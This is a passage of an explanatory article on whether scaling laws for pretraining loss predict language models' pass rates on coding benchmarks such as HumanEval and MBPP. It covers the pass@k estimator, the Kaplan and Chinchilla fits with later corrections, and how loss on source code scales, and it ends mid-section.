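# Do scaling laws for pretraining loss predict how well language models write code?

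## Pretraining loss, pass rates and what carrying over would mean

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or piece of punctuation) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on a very large body of text and source code and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the true next token a higher probability. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured on text held out from training.

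This loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and researchers describe the fall with scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that gives the loss as a function of model size, amount of data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Such formulas matter because researchers can fit them to small models, which are cheap to train, and use them to predict the loss of large, expensive ones. But programmers want code that works, and researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with automatic tests. Benchmark scores and loss are quite different measurements, so the regularity of the loss may not carry over to the scores.

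### Pretraining loss

Suppose the held-out text contains the Python line `return a + b`, which splits into four tokens. At each position, the model receives all the earlier text as input. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

| True next token | Probability under the model | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
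| `a` | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| `+` | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `b` | 0.90 | 0.105 |

The average of the last column, 0.484, is the loss on this line. Researchers also call it cross-entropy loss and measure it in nats. Real measurements use the same calculation on far more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set aside about 660 million tokens of web text as a test set.

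Because of the logarithm, a token that the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and each halving of the probability adds 0.693 nats, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. One token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats, more than three times the total for the line above.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is e^0.484, or 1.62, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.62 equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of perplexity is therefore the loss itself, 0.484 in this case. Raschka (2026) makes this point in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* when explaining a chart of OpenAI's models. Pachocki (2026) also treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI post with the original chart.

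Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, added special tokens for runs of spaces when they built Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, which let them represent code with about 30 percent fewer tokens. If the total loss on a file stayed the same, the average loss per token would rise by about 43 percent, even though the model predicted the file exactly as well as before. Because loss depends on tokenization in this way, Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to some of the constants in their formulas.

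### Programs that pass or fail

Pretraining loss on code measures how much probability a model assigns to the text a programmer wrote, and computing it doesn't involve running the code. A program with different variable names and a different algorithm may work just as well. Chen and colleagues examined BLEU, an older text-overlap score for grading generated code, and found that incorrect programs often scored higher than programs equivalent to the reference solution. They argued for running the code instead and released a benchmark for doing so.

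The benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 Python problems. Its makers wrote them by hand because public code on GitHub already contained solutions to many existing problems. For each problem, the model receives a function signature (the function's name and inputs) and a short description, often with an example or two, and must write the body of the function. The program is correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, which the model has not seen and which average 7.7 per problem.

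One of the easiest problems gives the signature of a function `incr_list` and the description "Return list with elements incremented by 1". Another requires a function that returns true if a number is prime. Chen and colleagues print eight programs that the 12-billion-parameter Codex wrote for the prime problem, of which three pass. Three of the five failures are the same loop, which is correct for every number above 1 but gets no credit on the benchmark because it treats 1 as prime.

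MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks. The description is usually a single sentence, and the typical solution is about five lines long. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (twice 37, minus 1). Unlike HumanEval, MBPP includes the tests in the prompt, as three lines of code that each state what the function should return for a given input. A model could in principle write a program that handles only those three inputs, but Austin and colleagues checked with further tests and found that this happened only occasionally.

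The wording of the problems also affects the pass rate. Some MBPP descriptions were vague, such as a request to count the squares in a rectangle, so Austin and colleagues edited and verified 426 of the tasks by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the same model, with the same pretraining loss, solved 63 percent of the original versions and 79 percent of the edited ones.

Two later benchmarks come up often. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces with their dates, so that researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. It had 511 problems by May 2024. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. For each one, the model must edit the project's code so that the related tests pass.

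### From samples to pass@k

A model that writes code picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it usually solves a given problem on some attempts and fails on others. The pass rate is the share of its programs that pass. Chen and colleagues show three example HumanEval problems for which a single program from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

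The usual benchmark score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes, averaged over the problems. If the true pass rate on a problem is p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is 1 minus that. Researchers do not know p, so they draw n programs and count the s that pass. Chen and colleagues show that using s/n in place of p gives estimates of pass@k that are consistently too low. Because (1 − p)^k is curved, underestimating p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the errors do not cancel.

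Their estimator avoids the problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − s, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. With n = 10 programs, of which s = 2 pass, and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five programs and C(8, 5) = 56 ways to pick five failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. Using 2/10 for p instead would give 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672. That is equivalent to drawing five programs from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failed program can be drawn more than once.

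The formula is unbiased because every group of five among the ten programs is five independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^5. The share of groups in which all five fail therefore equals (1 − p)^5 on average. For k = 1 the formula reduces to s/n. If fewer than k programs failed, every group of k contains a success and the estimate is 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem, for values of k up to 100.

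The choice of k changes which problems most affect the benchmark average. With the three pass rates above, pass@1 is 0.36, and nearly all of it comes from the easiest problem. At k = 100, the first two problems are almost certain to be solved, the hardest reaches 0.39, and the average is 0.80. Any further improvement has to come from the hardest problem, which contributed almost nothing at k = 1.

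Pass rates also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's choices are. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A pass@k figure therefore describes a model at a particular value of k, prompt format and temperature.

### Power laws on logarithmic axes

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. A loss L that falls with scale x as a power law has the form L = a · x^(−b), where a and b are constants. Multiplying x by ten always multiplies L by the same factor, 10^(−b). Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b · log x. A power law is therefore a straight line with slope −b on a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal steps multiply a value by equal factors.

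Fitted loss curves often include an extra term, the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never goes below. The table uses invented numbers to compare a pure power law with one that has an irreducible loss of 1. Both have an exponent of 0.1.

| Scale | Pure power law, 4 · x^(−0.1) | With a floor, 1 + 3 · x^(−0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
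| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.19 |

On logarithmic axes, the values in the middle column form an exactly straight line, and those in the right-hand column curve slightly. A straight line fitted to the five right-hand points comes within about 1.2 percent of each, but its slope gives an exponent of 0.065 instead of the true 0.1. At a scale of 100 million, the extended line gives a loss of 1.19, while the actual curve gives 1.48.

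*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make the estimated exponent less than half its true value. Statisticians see a similar problem when power laws are used to describe how often large and small values occur in a data set. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes is necessary for that kind of power law but far from sufficient.

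### Ordering, smoothness and extrapolation

The claim that loss "carries over" to code can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most modest claim is about ordering: of two models, the one with the lower loss has the higher pass rate. This is enough for choosing between two sets of training data. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) use a closely related measure, decision accuracy. They rank small models trained on different collections of text by benchmark score, then do the same with large models trained on the same collections. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. With 25 collections there are 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. To test the ordering claim, one would rank the models by loss instead of by small-scale score.

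How closely coding ability appears to follow loss depends on which models are compared. Within one family, bigger models tend to have lower loss and to do better at most things, so nearly any ability will appear to follow loss. Comparing models of the same size trained on different data is a harder test.

Smoothness means that the score changes gradually as scale increases and that a simple formula can describe the change. Scores can improve every time loss falls without improving smoothly. For example, three models with losses of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 might solve 1, 2 and 60 percent of a benchmark. Lower loss always goes with a higher score here, but the first two scores give no basis for predicting the third. Evidence for smoothness has to come from many models at closely spaced scales, because a jump and a steep slope look alike when the gaps are wide. Noise in small benchmarks makes them even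 harder to tell apart.

Extrapolation is the most demanding requirement, because a curve fitted to small models must give the right score for a much larger one. Smoothness does not guarantee that either. For example, four models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, might score 1.0, 2.0, 3.9 and 7.5 percent. A smooth curve on which the score doubles at every step fits these numbers well, and so does a smooth S-shaped curve on which the odds of success double. Over this range the curves differ by at most about half a percentage point, and a single HumanEval problem is worth 0.6, so the four scores cannot show which curve is right. Three steps later, the S-shaped curve reaches 39 percent and the other reaches 64.

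A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence about the next model, and for a long time it was most of the available evidence. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) criticizes earlier studies for generally reporting the parameters that best fit their data, often without checking them at larger scales.

The remedy is backtesting, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure for pass@k in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They choose an existing model trained with a lot of compute, fit the law only to models below some limit on training compute, and compare the forecast with the larger-compute model's actual result. Repeating this with different limits shows how far ahead the law can be trusted. Heineman and colleagues divide the forecast error by the true score, so a forecast of 64 percent for a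 model that scores 39 percent has an error of about 0.6. They use small models to predict the loss on the task, then use that loss to predict the score, so a mistake in the first stage feeds into the second.

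## How pretraining loss falls with model size, data and compute

Researchers have studied the fall in pretraining loss for longer than they have studied any later step between training compute and working code. They have fitted curves to hundreds of models and, in a few cases, tested the curves on models far larger than any used in the fit. The curves' general shape has held up well, but the fitted constants have been less stable, and the best-known set needed correcting.

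### Learning curves in four fields

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models for machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They did not test code generation. In each field, they took subsets of the training data, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each subset. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

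Error fell as a power law in the amount of data in all four fields, but at very different rates.

| Field | Error measured | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% |
| Language modeling, words | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 to 0.070 | 14 to 15% |
| Language modeling, characters | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 19% |
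| Image classification | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | 51% |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.296 to 0.299 | About 50% |

Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The exponent for language modeling is much smaller, at 0.066, so halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much data.

The "error" in this table varies in meaning from row to row. For translation it is the share of individual tokens that the model got wrong, which is a poor guide to whether a whole sentence was right. None of these measurements resembles checking whether a whole program works. The choice of measurement also changed the slope. For the image models, the exponent was 0.309 when only the model's top guess counted, 0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right, and 0.350 for cross-entropy loss. All three measures fell as power laws, but knowing the exponent for loss would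 not have given the exponent for either error rate.

Hestness and colleagues divide a learning curve into three regions:

- **Small data.** The model has too few examples to do better than guessing. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image models had a loss of around 6.9, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes gives.
- **Power law.** The error falls at the rates in the table above.
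- **Irreducible error.** The curve flattens because some errors are unavoidable, for example where the test data contain wrong labels.

They expected the last region in most real applications but reached it only on toy problems. A model of fixed size can stop improving earlier because it runs out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

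Changes in architecture moved the curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. Two quite different designs of word-level language model had nearly the same exponent. Switching the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, lowered the loss of the character-level models by about 5 percent but changed the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. With an exponent that small, getting the same 5 percent improvement from more data would require about 1.7 times as much of it.

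### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, did the same kind of work with transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They varied model size and training compute as well as data, and fitted a separate law for each. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their data sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

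| Quantity increased | Fitted law for the loss | Conditions | Fall in loss with a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample data, training to convergence | 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Large model, training stops when test loss stops falling | 20% |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | Best model size for the budget, ample data, small batches | 11% |

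Compute is measured in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10^19 operations each. The last figure in the table comes from 10^(−0.05), which is 0.891, so ten times the compute reduces the loss to 89.1 percent of its previous value. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and perplexity would fall from 20 to 14.5. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to 2.38. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

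Each law describes how loss falls when nothing else limits the model. If developers keep enlarging a model without adding data, the gains shrink and the model eventually overfits, learning details of its training text that do not help with new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid this. The compute law also assumes that the model is the right size for the compute budget. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The same compute can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

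Under these conditions, the compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law over six and the data law over slightly more than two. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A shallow, wide model came within 3 percent of the loss of a much deeper one of similar size.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss would eventually have to level off, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly. Their own equations also conflicted at large scales. They estimated that the best use of compute involved only slow growth in data, so the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put the crossing point at about 10,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten either way. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that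 DeepMind described in 2021, took about 6,700 petaflop-days.

### The irreducible loss

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted a power law with a floor to models of images, video, mathematics problems and images paired with text:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is model size, compute or data, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as x grows. L∞ can be interpreted as the entropy of the data, or the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. For example, a sentence that begins "She was born in" can continue in many ways, and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose. The reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation depends on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited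 data could model the text or images exactly.

For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the loss floor was easy to see. The fit put it at 3.13 nats per token, and models with a billion parameters came close to it. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate even from the largest models of the time, because it is hard to locate the floor from a curve that is still far above it. Their table gives a pure power law for language, with a compute exponent of 0.048.

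### How large a model to train

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor and two separate shortfalls into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These exponents are not directly comparable with the much smaller ones of Kaplan and colleagues, because α and β apply only to the part of the loss above E.

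The formula also gives the best model size for a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, where doubling the parameters halves the tokens. The loss is lowest when the benefit of slightly more parameters cancels the harm of slightly fewer tokens, which happens when α · A / N^α equals β · B / D^β. The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.2 times larger and is trained on about 3.2 times as much data.

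Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this power in three ways. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training runs, which gave 0.50. They also trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, fitted a parabola to the losses for each budget and took its lowest point, which gave 0.49. Minimizing the fitted formula gave 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.73, which implied that with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much data.

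Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments a model makes during training, which developers lower gradually over a run. Loss measured midway through a long run is therefore higher than the same model would reach in a shorter run whose learning rate had finished falling by that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the earlier work relied on such midway measurements, which made training on less data look less effective than it was and contributed to the advice to favor model size. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

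They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large collection of test texts. Both models were much larger than those used to fit the scaling law, but this is only one comparison, and the two models also differed in their optimizer and some other details.

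### Correcting the fit

The fitted formula had a problem that the headline advice did not reveal. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot, then fitted the same formula again. They obtained:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original fit differed for two reasons. The 2022 paper's optimizer stopped before it found the best constants, which one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also made the error bars too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

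The correction supports the original advice. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published constants implied about 70, which contradicted that ratio and the other two methods. Applying the corrected formula to Chinchilla and Gopher shows where Gopher did worse, although the resulting losses are calculated, not measured.

| Model | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with the floor of 1.8172 |
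|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |

Gopher gains a little from its size and loses more from its shortage of data. The whole difference is 0.026 nats, or 1.3 percent.

Under this formula, extra compute also lowers loss less as models grow. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers the calculated loss by 9.5 percent, close to the 11 percent from the pure power law. Starting from Chinchilla, the same tenfold increase lowers it by only 2.7 percent, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. The two laws nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues could study, but at the larger sizes that matter for a forecast, the power law predicts about four times the reduction.

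Much therefore depends on E, which is hard to measure. The correction raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, and including five unusual runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had left out raises it to 1.89. These shifts are large, given that Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 nats above the floor in the corrected formula. The ideal ratio of data to parameters is also uncertain. For budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. But the exact ratio matters less than this range suggests. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own equations that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

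### How robust the exponents are

Research from 2025 and 2026 generally supports the 20-to-1 ratio as a rule of thumb but gives less support to any particular exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous, with possible readings differing by up to 15.2 percent. Refitting with each reading did not meaningfully change the constants or the ratio. But when they shifted every model's parameter count by the same amount, up to about 40 million in either direction, the size exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Adding a fixed number of parameters can double the count for the smallest model but barely changes it for the largest, so the models appear to span a narrower range of sizes and the same fall in loss looks steeper.

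This error occurs in practice because researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings, the parameters that represent each token as a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song found that including embeddings raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

Exponents also differ between model families. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) gives exponents for loss against model size on a collection of Australian legal texts: 0.071 for GPT-2, 0.077 for Pythia, 0.081 for OPT and 0.103 for Qwen. The first three are close to the 0.076 from 2020, even though the training data and test text differ. Qwen's is noticeably higher. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, researchers usually fit such laws while holding the architecture and training data constant,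 so one set of constants need not fit every family.

Network shape can affect loss more than the 2020 results suggested. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports a test on models with randomly chosen shapes. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which has no term for shape, mispredicted the loss of models with a billion parameters by 11.8 to 13.4 percent, while a formula that included shape was off by at most 0.72 percent.

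Even with a consistent set of models, the data may not be enough to determine which curve is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published scaling ladders (series of models trained at increasing scales). For each ladder they ran the standard fitting procedure, then looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves. Some of this ambiguity came from poor optimization, because the standard fits were 2 to 180 percent worse than the best possible. Better optimization would not remove all of it, since two fits to artificial data that were within 1 percent of the best still differed by a factor of 75.

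Because the loss curves are so flat, estimates that differ greatly in compute can differ only slightly in loss. The difference in compute still matters to someone deciding whether to pay for a training run, because it determines the cost.

The parabola method has its own bias. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that it gives the wrong model size even on artificial data with no noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the error led to too few parameters and about $1.4 million in unnecessary compute. That is a modest amount for a training run of this size.

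Backtesting gives the most direct evidence on extrapolation. Delphi is a ladder of 88 models that Held and the Marin Community trained with one recipe. In a test reported in *Meta Models* (2026), researchers fitted several methods to the 81 runs that used the least compute and predicted the loss of the other seven, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The standard 2022 formula missed by 0.149 nats on average. The Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018, and a machine-learning method that adjusted the formula's predictions missed by 0.009. The loss of the larger models was therefore predictable, but the standard formula did not predict it well.

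*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a related failure on the same ladder. Its forecasts, like those of Heineman and colleagues, predicted loss from compute and then score from loss, with loss measured in bits per byte of text instead of per token. The curve from loss to score fitted well. But when the researchers held out enough of the larger models, the curve from compute to loss became inaccurate, which made the predicted scores poor.

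Part of the difficulty may come from adding the size and data terms together. *Skaling* (2026) combines them more like the 2020 formula does, so that the effect of more data depends on model size. On one large set of runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds, but the improvement was only about 6 percent for the most distant predictions.

A theory that explained the exponents would make extrapolation safer. Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes a formula for the data exponent that has no fitted parameters. The formula uses measurements of how quickly the next token in the text becomes easier to predict as the context grows, and how quickly the statistical connection between tokens weakens with distance.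 But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that models trained on random walks, which are sequences of random steps through a network of points, follow power laws about as well as models trained on language. A smooth fall in loss therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is learning anything as complex as language.

### Other text and other tasks

Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on text like the training data and on books, Wikipedia and a broad sample of web pages. As the models grew, loss on these other collections fell but stayed a roughly constant amount above loss on text like the training data. It depended almost entirely on that loss and hardly at all on how long a model had trained. None of the collections was source code, for which other researchers later fitted separate curves.

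"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was more cautious about ability than about loss. It said larger models would probably perform better, but left it to future work to test whether lower loss would lead to better results on language tasks. It also warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

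Henighan and colleagues trained their image models further to classify photographs. The error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, even among models whose original loss was already flattening near its floor, so a small improvement in loss can evidently matter a good deal for a task. In mathematics, models of different sizes with the same training loss solved problems about equally well at each level of difficulty. However, the researchers generated those problems automatically and trained the models on the same kind of problem, so the training matched the test much more closely than pretraining on general text matches programming.

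Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and a higher average score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects (67.6 percent against 60.0). It did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test either model on HumanEval or MBPP.

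## How loss on source code scales

Loss on source code falls smoothly with model size and data. Most of the curves in the previous section came from prose, though, and code has stricter syntax and far more repetition, so the same formulas might not fit it or might need different constants. Researchers disagree about how fast loss on code falls and about how much code a model of a given size needs.

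### What text pretraining is worth in Python

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much Python training data can be replaced by pretraining on English. They trained some transformers only on Python from public GitHub repositories. Others they pretrained on text, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then fine-tuned on Python. They varied both model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude.

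For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss without pretraining. Subtracting the Python used in fine-tuning leaves the "effective data transferred", D_T. When Python was scarce, D_T followed a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out embeddings.

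| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.9 × 10^4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 2.1 × 10^5 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the first row gives a D_T of 142 million characters, or about 475 times the Python used. Hernandez and colleagues report a measured value of roughly 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is accurate here only to within a factor of about two. The second row gives 546 million characters. In the text-only case, increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, about the same effect as increasing the Python a hundredfold.

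Ordinary web text contains some Python, which could have produced part of this effect. The larger text-only models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3 percent of their text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the text. If the Python already there had explained the result, the effective data should have doubled, but it increased by a factor of 4.5. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the natural language in the text.

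The power law broke down once Python data was plentiful. With large amounts of it, models with a million parameters even did better without pretraining. The evidence is also narrow because the experiments covered only transfer from English to Python and did not vary the amount of pretraining data, as *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out.

The models trained only on Python are the most direct evidence on whether loss on code follows the same laws as loss on prose. Hernandez and colleagues tried to fit the 2020 formula for loss as a function of model size and data to these models, but the fit was too poor to use for further analysis. They suspected that the cause was their training settings, which earlier researchers had tuned for prose. Later work supports that suspicion. Chen and colleagues found a power law in model size for Codex the same year, and OpenAI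 later forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own codebase.

### Why code has a lower loss

The cleanest comparison of code and prose comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained 88 models on each of six data sets, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer and nearly the same recipe throughout. One data set, StarCoder, is all code, and another, FineWeb, is web text. They fitted two formulas to each. The first is the 2022 formula, which adds separate terms for size and data. The second adds an irreducible loss to the 2020 formula:

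L(N, D) = E + ((A / N)^(α/β) + B / D)^β

| Training data | Formula | Irreducible loss, E | Size exponent, α | Data exponent, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (code) | 2022 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 2022 | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| StarCoder (code) | 2020 with floor | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| FineWeb (web text) | 2020 with floor | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The floor for code is about 1.3 nats per token lower under either formula. The exponents are much closer together, especially under the second formula. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could also convert one curve into the other. For a model trained on code and a model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of educational web text,

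loss on code ≈ 0.63 · (loss on web text − 1.97)^1.10 + 0.85

A web-text loss of 2.97 corresponds to a code loss of 1.48, and a web-text loss of 2.47 to a code loss of 1.14. This relationship between the two losses also held for models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the compute of any model used to fit it. This evidence suggests that loss is predictable on code much as it is on prose.

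Much of a typical source file is easy to predict. After `for i in range(10)` in Python, the next token is almost certainly a colon, followed by a new line and an indent. Import statements and standard templates recur across thousands of projects with small changes. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Scaling Laws for Code* and support it with evidence from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The technique speeds up generation more for code than for prose because the drafts are right more often.

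A model can have a low average loss on code and still be very uncertain about a few tokens. Suppose it gives 90 of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other ten a probability of 0.30. The average loss is 0.129 nats per token, and those ten tokens account for 93 percent of the total. They may be the tokens where the programmer chose an algorithm or a boundary condition.

### From nats per token to bits per character

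The comparison above works because all the models used one tokenizer. Most published losses do not share one, and loss per token depends on how the text is split. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes this effect. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, use bits per character:

bits per character = (loss in nats per token / 0.693) × (tokens / characters)

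The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts nats to bits. In the following invented example, two models predict the same 1,000-character file.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.60 nats |
| Total loss on the file | 200 nats | 240 nats |
| Bits per character | 0.289 | 0.346 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but is worse at predicting the file.

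A model that guesses uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has a loss of 16 bits per token. At an average of four characters per token, that is 4 bits per character, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as the ceiling on loss for one large set of training runs.

Bits per character can't be compared across different texts, because a corpus full of boilerplate will score lower than one full of unusual algorithms, whichever model is better. Context length also affects the score, because splitting a long file into pieces removes earlier definitions from the model's input. Xuyang and colleagues reduce this problem by using overlapping windows, so that every token scored after the first window has at least three quarters of a window of text before it.

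### How much code a model needs

Luo and colleagues ran the larger test of how model size and amount of data together affect loss on code. They trained 117 models on 2 to 128 billion tokens each. They report model sizes from 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, although the largest model in their list of runs has 3.18 billion. The training code came from public GitHub repositories in many languages. They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens of a company's private production code, which the models were unlikely to have trained on.

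The 2022 formula, fitted to these runs, became:

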